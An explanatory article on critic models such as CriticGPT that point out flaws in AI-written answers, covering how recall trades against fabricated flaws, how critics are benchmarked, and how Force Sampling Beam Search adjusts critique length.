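# Decoding and selection methods that trade a critic model's recall against fabricated flaws

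## What a critic model produces and how its errors are counted

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. The answer may be a program, a proof, a summary or a single factual sentence, written by a person or another model. A critic can miss real flaws or report flaws that do not exist. A developer can shift the balance between these errors without retraining the critic, by changing how it generates text (decoding) or which of its outputs are kept (selection). In general, a critic that lists more flaws catches more real ones and also invents more.

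### Why people use critics

Training a model for this purpose goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to find errors in summaries. People who used the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

Critic models are meant to address a weakness in how developers train assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and their preferences train a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as usually a language model converted to output a single score and trained to score preferred answers higher. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores. If raters overlook an error, training treats the flawed answer as good. The problem grows as models improve because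 the remaining mistakes become subtler, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives this as the reason for building a critic.

Human raters often miss errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. For code, the main evidence comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. The study's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review, yet they caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt.

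The same study ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much 6% of the time. The two rates are loosely comparable at best, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. For the other 76% of those answers, the critique did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

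### A critique as a list of claims

CriticGPT writes its critiques in a fixed format. It quotes a passage from the answer and comments on it, and may then do the same for other passages. In its papers, OpenAI calls the quoted passages highlights. Each alleged flaw is a claim, and the critique is the critic's whole output on one answer.

In one published example, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts the requested path to an absolute path and checks whether it starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quotes the line with the `startswith` test and comments that it is insecure, because a user could bypass it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a directory with a similar name. The claim is correct. For example, the function would open `/safedir_private/keys.txt` because that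 path begins with the same eight characters. However, the suggested fix, comparing paths with `os.path.commonpath`, is incomplete because it handles the similar name but not the symbolic link.

In another comment on the same program, CriticGPT criticized the function for opening files only for reading and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities", though the user never asked to write to a file. It also warned that printing an error message could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues present this as an example of the critic catching a security hole but overstating the severity of the other issues.

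A claim of that lesser kind is a nitpick if it is true but too minor to be worth the reader's attention. A fabricated flaw, which many papers call a hallucinated bug, is a problem the answer does not have, and it can be hard to spot. In a second published example, CriticGPT's critique of some encryption code includes the complaints that the code discards an authentication tag and that it imports a library under the name `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" `Cryptodome`. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the critique is a hallucinated bug, without saying which. The complaint about the tag is correct, because the code decrypts messages without checking whether anyone has altered them. The complaint about the name is more likely to be the fabricated one, because the library in question, pycryptodome, installs as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. A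 reader who did not know this would have to look it up, and that extra work is part of the harm a fabricated flaw does.

Some fabrication comes from the task itself. Saunders and colleagues made their model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. In that case the model can only nitpick or invent flaws, unless a separate judgement first decides whether the answer needs a critique.

The line between a nitpick and a real flaw depends on how the work will be used. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) sort alleged errors in proofs into "not real", "minor" and "substantial", and note that an error that is forgivable in a proof sketch might cause a serious accident in production software.

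The same critic can also find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, because its critiques are sampled. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, and sampling means drawing from those probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this does not change "what the model knows".

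### Precision and recall, counted two ways

Precision is the share of a critic's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Both depend on what one counts as a report and as a real flaw.

When errors are counted by claim, precision is the share of the critic's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. When errors are counted by answer, the critic flags an answer if it makes at least one claim about it. Precision is then the share of flagged answers that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags.

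The two counts can rank critics in opposite orders. Suppose four of ten programs are flawed, with eight real flaws among them. Critic A comments only on the four flawed programs and reports one real flaw and two fabricated ones in each. Critic B finds seven of the eight real flaws, including at least one in each flawed program. It fabricates no flaws in those programs, but it reports one fabricated flaw in each of three sound programs.

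| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims / all claims | 4 / 12 | 7 / 10 |
| Precision by claim | 33% | 70% |
| Recall by claim | 50% | 88% |
| Precision by answer | 100% | 57% |
| Recall by answer | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 50% |

A programmer who plans to fix everything on the list should prefer B. A makes no errors in deciding which programs to accept, and its score would still be perfect if all twelve of its claims were fabricated, because counting by answer gives full credit for rejecting a bad program even when the claimed flaw isn't real.

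Per-answer precision also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. A critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has 89% precision when half the answers are flawed, but only 30% when one in twenty is.

Counting by claim requires a list of the real flaws, and no such list is complete. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), half with known flaws and half that they had checked and found clean. A language model matched each claim to the known flaws. Unmatched claims and all comments on clean requests counted as false. The best tool averaged 15% precision and 24% recall. That precision is probably too low, since a correct claim that the original reviewers never made also counts as false. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the reference critiques, so their recall measures agreement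 with what GPT-4 noticed.

Labels on whole answers have the same weakness. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, examined apparent false alarms on olympiad proofs that human graders had passed. Of 20 from GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, nine pointed to minor errors, and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that even after an audit of the labels, many of the rejections counted as false were of programs with real defects. Published false-alarm rates for strong critics are therefore often too high.

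### Converting figures from proof checking

The definitions above treat a flaw as the "positive" class, so a true positive is a real flaw caught and a false positive is a false alarm. Many papers on proof checking reverse these terms by treating a valid proof as the positive class, so a false positive is a flawed proof accepted as valid.

| Flaw as the positive class | Valid proof as the positive class |
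|---|---|
| Recall on flawed proofs | True negative rate (TNR) |
| False-alarm rate | False negative rate (FNR), or 1 minus the true positive rate (TPR) |
| Share of flawed proofs missed | False positive rate, or 1 minus TNR |

Nie and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both count this way. For example, when GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 graded olympiad solutions in a single pass, Huang and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 0.917, which is a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The convention is not universal in proof checking. Sun (2026) uses "false positive" in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* to mean a pedantic rejection of a sound proof, which is a false alarm, whereas in the other two papers it means a missed error.

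### How OpenAI rated critiques

McAleese and colleagues counted neither by claim nor by answer. Their contractors saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged:

- whether the critique pointed out a particular bug described in advance, which the study calls critique-bug inclusion;
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem (comprehensiveness);
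- whether it contained at least one nitpick;
- whether it contained at least one "fake problem", the form's term for a fabricated flaw;
- how concise it was, and how good overall.

The bug-inclusion and comprehensiveness ratings are rough proxies for recall, and the questions on nitpicks and fake problems are rough proxies for precision. Contractors reported whether a critique had any fabricated flaws, not how many, so a critique with one fabricated claim out of six scores no better on that question than one with six out of six.

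Ratings were more consistent within a group of four than across groups, so the study mostly reports how often one critic beat another. It converts these win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. If critic A's score is *D* points higher than critic B's, A should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of comparisons, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

The bugs came from two sources. For the Human Inserted Bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle error and described it as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, a function that should build *n* separate lists is edited to return the same list *n* times, so changing one changes them all. The paper's example of a nitpick is a critique that complains about the function's name instead. Contractors also had to check that a critic missed the new bug in at least one of three samples,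 though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The Human Detected Bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, from programs to which an earlier rater had given a low score and a clear explanation.

Inserted bugs are harder to find and more severe on average than detected bugs, but they are not mistakes a model would naturally make. Detected bugs are natural, but because a person has already found each one, they are easier to find than the typical error that raters miss. Neither set can include natural errors that nobody noticed, which are the errors a critic is most needed to find.

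Contractors agreed with one another much more on whether a critique included the reference bug than on other questions, such as whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. Contractors checking for a specified bug know what to look for, but to call a claim fake they must establish for themselves that the code is fine. When comparing methods that trade one kind of error for the other, the study's evidence on catching known bugs is therefore firmer than its evidence on spurious claims.

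### More claims, more of both

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and fabricated flaws. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more of the inserted and detected bugs. Contractors working alone made fewer comments than the models, and the researchers rank this first among the reasons the contractors caught fewer bugs.

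Longer critiques catch more bugs and contain more fabrications partly because they make more claims. Suppose each claim independently has a 20% chance of identifying a given bug and a 10% chance of being fabricated. A critique with one claim then catches the bug 20% of the time and contains a fabrication 10% of the time. With four claims, the figures are 59% and 34%, and with eight, they are 83% and 57%. The critic's ability to judge code and its precision per claim haven't changed, but ratings of whole critiques would show large increases in both bugs caught and fabrications.

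Real critics may do worse than this, because they tend to find the most obvious flaws first, leaving fewer to find as they make more claims. Figures from Zeng and colleagues are consistent with this. With one review tool, the model DeepSeek-R1 made 1.7 claims per pull request, with 25.5% recall and 14.6% precision. With another, which also gave it warnings from conventional code-analysis software, it made eight claims per request, with 28.4% recall and 3.3% precision. Nearly five times as many claims came with only three more points of recall, although the tools differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of making more claims. To manage the trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets users adjust how strongly it favors longer critiques.

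## How to tell a better critic from a more or less talkative one

A critic can raise its recall just by reporting more flaws, so higher recall does not show that it has become better at telling real flaws from fabricated ones. Judging a method requires comparing it with what the original critic could have achieved just by changing how many flaws it reports.

Each setting of a critic gives one operating point, which consists of the real flaws it catches and the false claims it makes. The frontier is the curve that shows the most real flaws the critic can catch for any number of false claims. Some methods only move a critic along its frontier, which can still be useful to someone who wants a different balance. A method improves the critic only if it moves the frontier outward, so that the critic catches more real flaws for the same number of false claims.

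### A worked example

Suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws. Critic A catches 40 of them and makes 20 false claims on its quiet setting, and catches 70 and makes 80 false claims on its talkative setting. Critic B catches 60 and makes 40 false claims. B's recall and precision both lie between those of A's two settings, so neither critic is obviously better.

A fair comparison of critics A and B counts the real flaws each catches with the same number of false claims. A's quiet setting catches 40 flaws with 20 false claims, and its talkative setting catches 70 with 80. A has no setting that makes 40 false claims, but a user can imitate one by picking a setting at random for each program, with a two-thirds chance of the quiet one. On average, this catches ⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 70 = 50 real flaws and makes ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 80 = 40 false claims. B catches 60 flaws with the same 40 false claims,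 so on a plot of flaws caught against false claims, it lies above the line that joins A's two settings.

| | Real flaws caught | False claims | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quiet | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A, talkative | 70 | 80 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| A, mixed 2:1 | 50 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The line should be drawn on a plot of real flaws against false claims, because precision does not average the way they do. The 2:1 average of A's two precisions is 0.60, but the mixture's actual precision is 0.56 because the talkative setting produces more claims per program.

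The line is also only the minimum that A can achieve between its two settings. A well-chosen intermediate setting might catch more than 50 flaws with 40 false claims, and if it caught 60, B would be no better than A. A method below the line is worse than random mixing, but we can't conclude that a method above it is better than the original critic until someone has tried that critic's intermediate settings.

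Two critics are simpler to compare when one has both higher precision and higher recall. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without its search procedure was much more precise than the production version of ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, but could be less comprehensive. CriticGPT might just have been more cautious. The production model had also been trained with more data and computing power, so they trained a version of ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version.

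### Why a cut-off only slides along the frontier

Many selection methods score each claim and keep those above a cut-off. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, limits how well any such method can do. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the flaw is real than if it is not. Among all rules that use the same evidence and let through the same share of false claims, keeping the claims with the highest likelihood ratios retains the most true ones. If a score already ranks claims in this order, no other rule using the same evidence can beat a cut-off on that score, and changing the cut-off only selects another point on the frontier between recall and fabricated flaws.

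Suppose, for example, that Critic A's talkative setting makes the same 60 claims as its quiet one plus 90 more, and that the critic labels the 60 "confident" and the 90 "tentative". Of the confident claims, 40 are true and 20 false. Of the tentative ones, 30 are true and 60 false. The confident label appears on 57% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The ratio for the tentative label is about 0.57.

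With a limit of 40 false claims, the best rule is to keep every confident claim and a random third of the tentative ones. That third adds 10 real flaws and 20 false claims, for a total of 50 real flaws and 40 false claims, the same as in the random mixture. Replacing confident claims with more tentative ones would find fewer real flaws within the same limit, because the confident group has two real flaws for every false claim, compared with one for every two false claims in the tentative group.

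Reaching B's 60 flaws requires some way to tell the tentative claims apart. Suppose a further check, such as running the program, splits them into a group of 40, of which 20 are real, and a group of 50, of which 10 are real. Keeping the confident claims and the group of 40 gives 60 real flaws and 40 false claims, which is B's result.

A method can make such a separation by adding evidence, such as a test result, a reference document or a person's judgement, or by drawing out knowledge that the model already has but the first score did not reflect. Rescaling a score does neither. If a developer corrects an overconfident critic by changing every "90% sure" to "70% sure", the claims stay in the same order and the frontier does not move. Changing the cut-off also cannot recover the 30 flaws that critic A never mentions, because finding them requires new claims.

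Nie and colleagues make the same argument about proof checking, that a threshold selects a point on the checker's curve but does not raise the curve. To test whether repeated sampling would help, they asked the same model for up to 64 separate verdicts on each proof and used the share of rejections as a score. Recall at a given false-alarm rate rose at first and then levelled off. This is expected, because a single verdict is a noisy measure of the model's tendency to reject the proof, and more verdicts only reduce that noise. Their own method, OSVerify, did raise the curve by having the model judge one alleged error at a time.

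People can also supply evidence that the critic's own score lacks. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors edit CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques struck a better balance between catching real flaws and avoiding fabricated ones than the models achieved alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so much of the gain probably came from their judgment about which of the critic's claims to keep.

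### Why one summary score cannot settle the matter

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of real flaws caught, divided by the sum of the number of claims and the number of real flaws. In the table above, critic A's F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in its talkative setting, although its ability to judge code has not changed.

This is because adding a claim raises F1 whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.50, that means any chance above 25%, so A's tentative claims, a third of which are right, improve the score. But a reader who spends twenty minutes refuting each false claim might not want them. F1's penalty for false claims is fixed and may be unrelated to how much they burden the reader.

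A low F1 can also hide a real improvement. A critic C that catches 30 flaws with only 5 false claims would have an F1 of 0.44, lower than anything in the table. But in this example, A can get down to 5 false claims only by using its quiet setting on a quarter of the programs and staying silent on the rest, which would catch about 10 flaws. C is therefore far better than A for a reader who will tolerate few false claims.

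Accuracy and AUROC have similar problems. Nie and colleagues point out that when valid solutions are rare, a checker can achieve high accuracy by rejecting everything. If 5% of proofs are valid, such a checker is 95% accurate but useless. They also object to AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid proof ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one. AUROC covers every cut-off, including those with false-alarm rates that no user would accept, so two checkers with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the cut-offs users would accept.

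### What a fair comparison has to match

Nie and colleagues instead fix the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and compare recall within that limit. The choice of limit can greatly change the result. When GPT-5-mini gave a single verdict on each solution in Putnam100, a set of solutions to problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, its recall was 63.1% with a limit of 10% and zero with a limit of 5%. The model did find errors, but its single verdicts gave only one false-alarm rate, which was above 5%, and Nie and colleagues score such cases as if the checker had passed every proof.

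The figures from this design are best cases, because each cut-off was chosen on the same proofs used for the final score. Very strict limits on false alarms also make the results unstable, because a single sound proof that looks suspicious can determine the cut-off. With no false alarms allowed, GPT-5-mini with 16 verdicts per solution averaged 28.5% recall on Putnam100, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points across resamples.

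When the measure counts claims rather than whole answers, the comparison also has to match the number of claims. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers found after the researchers inserted them into scientific papers. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, a single prompt caught 59.8% of the errors. OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, caught 71.6%. Nguyen and colleagues say such systems outperform a single prompt mainly by letting models make more comments. Elsewhere in the study, OpenAIReview averaged 19 comments per paper and a single prompt 3.7, although with different underlying models. OpenAIReview's higher recall may therefore come partly or entirely from making more comments.

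The same caution applies to the finding that six models together caught 83.3% of the inserted errors. A pool of critics always has at least the recall of its best member, but it also collects every member's false claims. Two other systems, coarse and Reviewer3, caught only 20.7% and 26.5% in their best configurations, but they give just five to ten high-priority comments per paper. Without counts of false claims, we can't compare these systems' frontiers between recall and false claims.

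A cap on the number of claims helps to compare critics only if researchers apply it to both recall and precision. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which five model "skeptics" look for limitations that a scientific paper does not state, and defend each claim against a model playing the paper's authors. Its recall measure counts only the first ten claims per paper. When the system broke its concerns down into a further level of narrower ones, recall rose by 1.3 points, from 36.1% to 37.4%, while precision fell by 18.2 points, from 40.3% to 22.1%. This may have been a bad trade, but precision counted every claim, so any claim after the tenth could lower precision but could never raise recall.

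Extra computing power can also make a method look better than it is. *Tree-of-Concerns* compares its full system, at about $2.40 per paper, with a single step-by-step prompt at $0.08. The full system's recall is 3.5 points higher and its precision is 17.8 points higher. The paper attributes the gain to the system's design, because some other expensive systems did worse than the cheap prompt. Those results show that spending more is not enough by itself, but the same money might have worked as well with a different method. A stronger test would be to run the cheap prompt about thirty times, for the same $2.40, and keep the claims that recur. Nie and colleagues make this kind of comparison. They give OSVerify and repeated voting equal budgets of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and count every stage of their own method.

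Finally, the critics need to face the same share of flawed work. Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the critic, but the burden on the reader also depends on what the critic reads. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are sound, *R* the critic's recall on flawed proofs and *F* its false-alarm rate. If an expert reads every proof that the critic passes, Nie and colleagues show that the number of proofs read for each sound one found is

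1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)).

If a critic has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, an expert who reads only the proofs it passes will read 1.2 proofs for each sound one when half of all proofs are sound, and 5.2 when one in twenty is. Raising recall to 90% reduces the second figure to 3.1 but barely changes the first. The critic's precision would also change with the share of proofs that are sound, so precision figures from two different test sets cannot show which critic is better.

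### Incomplete answer keys make precision look too low

All of these comparisons require deciding which claims are true. Most benchmarks use an answer key, either a list of known flaws or a set of verdicts on whole answers. Any gap in the key makes correct claims count as false.

Strong critics are penalized most when graders miss critical errors. In the manual review by Huang and colleagues, such missed errors accounted for 8 of 10 apparent false alarms for Gemini 3 Pro and nearly half for GPT-5, but almost none for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The benchmark counted all of these rejections as wrong, so it understated the gap between the strong models and the weak one.

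The correction can be large. Huang and colleagues tested a procedure that rejects a proof if any of several checks reports an error. With GPT-5-mini, the procedure had a measured false-alarm rate of 15.0% on 1,000 olympiad solutions. Of 20 sampled false alarms, ten pointed to critical errors, six to minor ones, and four were nonsense. If the sample is typical, the true rate is about 8%, or about 3% if rejections for minor errors also count as correct.

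These corrected rates are probably somewhat too favorable to the model, because the review covered only proofs that the graders had passed and the model had rejected, and relabelling those can only improve the model's results. Proofs that both the graders and the model passed may also contain errors, and finding those would lower the model's measured recall.

*Tree-of-Concerns* took its answer key from weaknesses that peer reviewers had noted and criticisms in later papers. Its developers then examined 100 of the system's claims that matched nothing in the key:

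| Unmatched claims | Share |
|---|---|
| Real, but more specific than the entry in the key | 40% |
| Plausible, but not recorded by any reviewer or later paper | 27% |
| Already admitted in the paper under review | 20% |
| Factually wrong | 13% |

By this count, 67% of the apparent false positives were valid or plausibly valid. Counting the overly specific claims as correct would raise the system's measured precision from 40.3% to about 64%, and counting the plausible ones too would raise it to about 80%. The developers sorted the claims themselves and acknowledge that this could have biased the results, especially for the plausible group. They also reviewed only their own system's claims, so it would be wrong to compare the corrected 80% with the uncorrected 22.5% for the single step-by-step prompt, which might also rise after a similar review.

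An incomplete answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose critic B and another critic each make 100 claims. B finds 60 real flaws, all of them in the key. Of the other critic's claims, 50 match the key, 30 are real flaws missing from the key, and 20 are false. Measured against the key, B's precision is 0.60 and the other critic's is 0.50, but the other critic's true precision is 0.80.

Answer keys can distort recall as well. Of 50 limitations that no system in the *Tree-of-Concerns* tests found, 42% required information from outside the paper, often from work published years later. A critic that reads only the paper could not have found those limitations, so perfect recall was impossible.

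### Pooled keys and planted errors

One remedy is to build the key from every valid flaw that any reviewer finds. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) collected the flaws that human reviewers and five AI systems raised in 600 machine-learning papers. A language model checked each alleged flaw against the paper, merged duplicates and rated the severity of the valid ones. A flaw that only one reviewer noticed could still enter the key, and the model was not told how many reviewers had raised each flaw.

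This gives critics credit for real flaws that human reviewers missed, but the pool still lacks any flaw that nobody raised, so recall comes out too high. Recall also depends on which critics take part, because adding a talkative one enlarges the pool and lowers everyone else's recall. If the checking model accepts a fabricated flaw, the critic that invented it gains recall. Phan and colleagues report fabricated flaws separately from recall, so the two need to be read together. One of the AI systems, Reviewer2, matched or exceeded human reviewers on flaw recall, but recall alone doesn't show whether it is more perceptive or only makes more claims.

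Researchers know which errors they planted, so they can measure recall without knowing every flaw in the original text. Planting errors does not help them measure precision. Nguyen and colleagues state that their benchmark measures only recall, because a comment on an unaltered passage may be a fabrication or a correct report of an existing mistake, and only an expert could tell which. The researchers also checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be valid, with five ambiguous and two not errors.

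User votes on a public version of OpenAIReview give a partial view of precision. Users saw 27,587 comments, about 20 per review, and voted on 690 of them, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model sorted the rejected comments by the likely reason for the vote, classing 39% as false positives, 17% as trivial nitpicks and 15% as unreasonable requests for detail. These figures cannot give an overall precision because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments. Users are also not always right about the comments they reject. The model judged 22% of the rejected comments to be correct points that the author had dismissed.

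## Force Sampling Beam Search step by step

Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) is the search procedure McAleese and colleagues used to adjust how much CriticGPT reports. It forces the critic to keep adding claims, scores the resulting critiques with a reward model, and picks one based on a combination of its score and length. Maja Trębacz, a co-author, proposed and implemented it.

OpenAI trained the reward model on the same ratings it used to train the critic. Contractors compared several critiques of one program and rated their overall quality. They were instructed to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. The reward model learned to predict the resulting rankings, so its score already reflects how the contractors weighed coverage against false claims. It gives each critique a single score and does not score individual claims.

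### The algorithm

When CriticGPT quotes a passage from an answer, it opens the quotation with three backticks, the usual marker for a block of code. FSBS uses this format to force new claims:

1. Append three backticks to the critique, which is empty at the start. The critic must now quote part of the answer and comment on it. Sample *n* = 4 continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the *k* = 2 with the highest scores.
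3. Remove the end-of-sequence token, with which a language model marks its text as finished, from each kept critique. If the last paragraph contains no highlight, remove that too. Append three backticks again and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Keep the two best and repeat, for *d* = 4 rounds in all.
5. From all the critiques of all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights.

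In the last step, rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages. The first round produces four critiques, and each of the other three rounds adds eight by extending two critiques in four ways. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, or in general *n*[*k*(*d* − 1) + 1].

### What each step is for

A critic normally stops when it samples the end-of-sequence token. CriticGPT without search tends to stop early because its training made it conservative. The appended backticks prevent the critic from stopping at that point, but it still selects which passage to quote and what to write about it.

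Forcing more claims is risky on its own, because it does nothing to make the next claim true. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a 2026 study of repeated review, a model that had already reviewed a piece of work had to look for new errors in a second round. Compared with a single round, the average number of findings rose from 9.3 to 15.2. True findings rose only from 2.64 to 3.03, while false ones rose from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight new false findings for each new true one. In one case, the first round found three true errors. Only one of the second round's seven new findings was true, and the other six included style suggestions and speculation about performance. The paper's explanation is that the first round uses up the easy errors, and asking for more then leads the model to invent them.

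FSBS handles this with the reward model, which should give a low score to a critique whose latest addition is worthless. Scoring after every round also makes better use of the samples than scoring only finished critiques. Suppose each continuation adds exactly one comment, each comment has an even chance of being good, and the reward model always scores good comments above bad ones. With a budget of 16 comments, a developer could sample four complete critiques of four comments each. The chance that at least one critique has four good comments is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 23%. If the developer instead samples four candidates for the first comment, keeps a good one, samples four for the second, and so on, the chance of getting four good comments is (15/16)⁴, or 77%.

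One reason to keep two critiques at each round instead of one is that reward models make mistakes. If the reward model ranks the best opening second, the search can still build on it.

The clean-up in step 3 removes closing remarks. In the `/safedir` example, CriticGPT's critique ends with "These issues must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation." If the search left that sentence in place, the next highlight would come after the conclusion. Removing it makes the critique look unfinished, so another comment follows naturally.

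Each continuation runs until the critic ends the critique, and it may contain several highlights, so a search with only four rounds can produce critiques with five, six or seven. The reward model scores these complete critiques, which resemble the ones it was trained on, and FSBS then reopens them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a similar search over answers, but there each step adds one line, a judging model scores the unfinished answer, and the end-of-sequence token ends the answer permanently.

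Step 5 considers critiques from every round because the longest is often not the best. If FSBS returned only critiques from the last round, each would contain at least four highlights, even for a program with one bug. Keeping the earlier critiques also lets a user who wants a longer or shorter critique apply a new modifier to the same 28 candidates without sampling again.

### How the length modifier works

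McAleese and colleagues at one point call the modifier a "length penalty", which is misleading because the formula adds the term to the score. A positive modifier favors length, a negative one penalizes it, and a modifier of zero makes the selection depend only on the reward model's score. A positive modifier sets how many points of reward score the user will give up for one more highlight.

Suppose the best critiques the search finds for a program have two, three, four and five highlights, with reward scores of 1.9, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.9 respectively. The table shows their combined scores under four values of the modifier, with the highest score for each value in bold.

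| Highlights | Reward score (modifier 0) | Modifier 0.1 | Modifier 0.3 | Modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.9** | **2.1** | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | **2.6** | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | **3.4** |

The reward score drops by 0.2 points from two highlights to three, so any modifier below 0.2 selects the critique with two. The score drops by another 0.8 points from three highlights to five, or 0.4 per added highlight, so modifiers between 0.2 and 0.4 select the critique with three and modifiers above 0.4 select the one with five.

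No modifier selects the critique with four highlights. Going from three highlights to four lowers the reward score by 0.5, and going from four to five lowers it by only 0.3, so any modifier large enough to offset the first drop also offsets the second. On a plot of reward score against number of highlights, the line from the three-highlight critique to the five-highlight one passes through 1.3 at four highlights, and the four-highlight critique scores 1.2. This formula never selects a critique below such a line. A user who needs exactly four highlights would have to ask for the best four-highlight critique directly.

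The same modifier can give different programs critiques of different lengths. Suppose a second program's critiques with two, three, four and five highlights score 1.0, 1.3, 1.2 and 0.6. A modifier of 0.3 selects four highlights for this program and three for the first, for a total reward score of 2.9. Every other way of dividing seven highlights between the two programs scores lower. For example, four for the first program and three for the second gives 2.5. In general, no other selection with the same number of highlights can have a higher total reward score, because it would also have a higher combined total and the formula would have picked it. Unlike a fixed quota of four claims per program, the modifier therefore adds the extra claims where the reward model estimates they do the least damage.

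### Results for CriticGPT and ChatGPT

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier for each model, based on the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of the critiques found during the search. ChatGPT writes longer critiques than CriticGPT, so the same percentile corresponds to more highlights for ChatGPT.

| Percentile of length | CriticGPT, average highlights | ChatGPT, average highlights |
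|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

Unless the study specifies otherwise, "CriticGPT" in its results means the trained critic with FSBS at the 50th percentile.

The main test used the Human Detected Bugs, which are ChatGPT's own mistakes. The study plotted how often each critic won on comprehensiveness against how often it won on avoiding fabricated flaws and nitpicks. CriticGPT's settings form a curve. Raising the modifier makes critiques more comprehensive but adds spurious claims, and lowering it does the opposite.

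Without the search, CriticGPT was more precise than the production version of ChatGPT but sometimes less comprehensive. With the search at its default setting, it wrote comprehensive critiques more often than ChatGPT on both inserted and detected bugs, still with substantially lower rates of nitpicks and fabricated flaws. Contractors preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's on detected bugs 62.7% of the time. The study's 69% confidence interval for that figure is 59.6% to 65.8%, and a conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

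FSBS also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive when it used the reward model trained on the critique ratings. But those critiques did not reach high precision at any setting, and they covered less of the frontier than CriticGPT's did.

Length explains part of this. ChatGPT's shortest setting averaged four highlights, as many as CriticGPT's default. It had no setting as short as CriticGPT's two shortest, so it would have missed the most precise part of the curve even if its claims had been equally reliable. Comparing the two models at the same percentile would also be unfair to ChatGPT, because the settings that match in length are CriticGPT's 50th and 75th percentiles and ChatGPT's 10th and 25th.

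The rest of the difference probably comes from the candidate critiques. A reward model can only choose among the critiques the critic writes, so if nearly all of them contain a spurious claim, the best one usually will too. The result suggests that search cannot substitute for training the critic.

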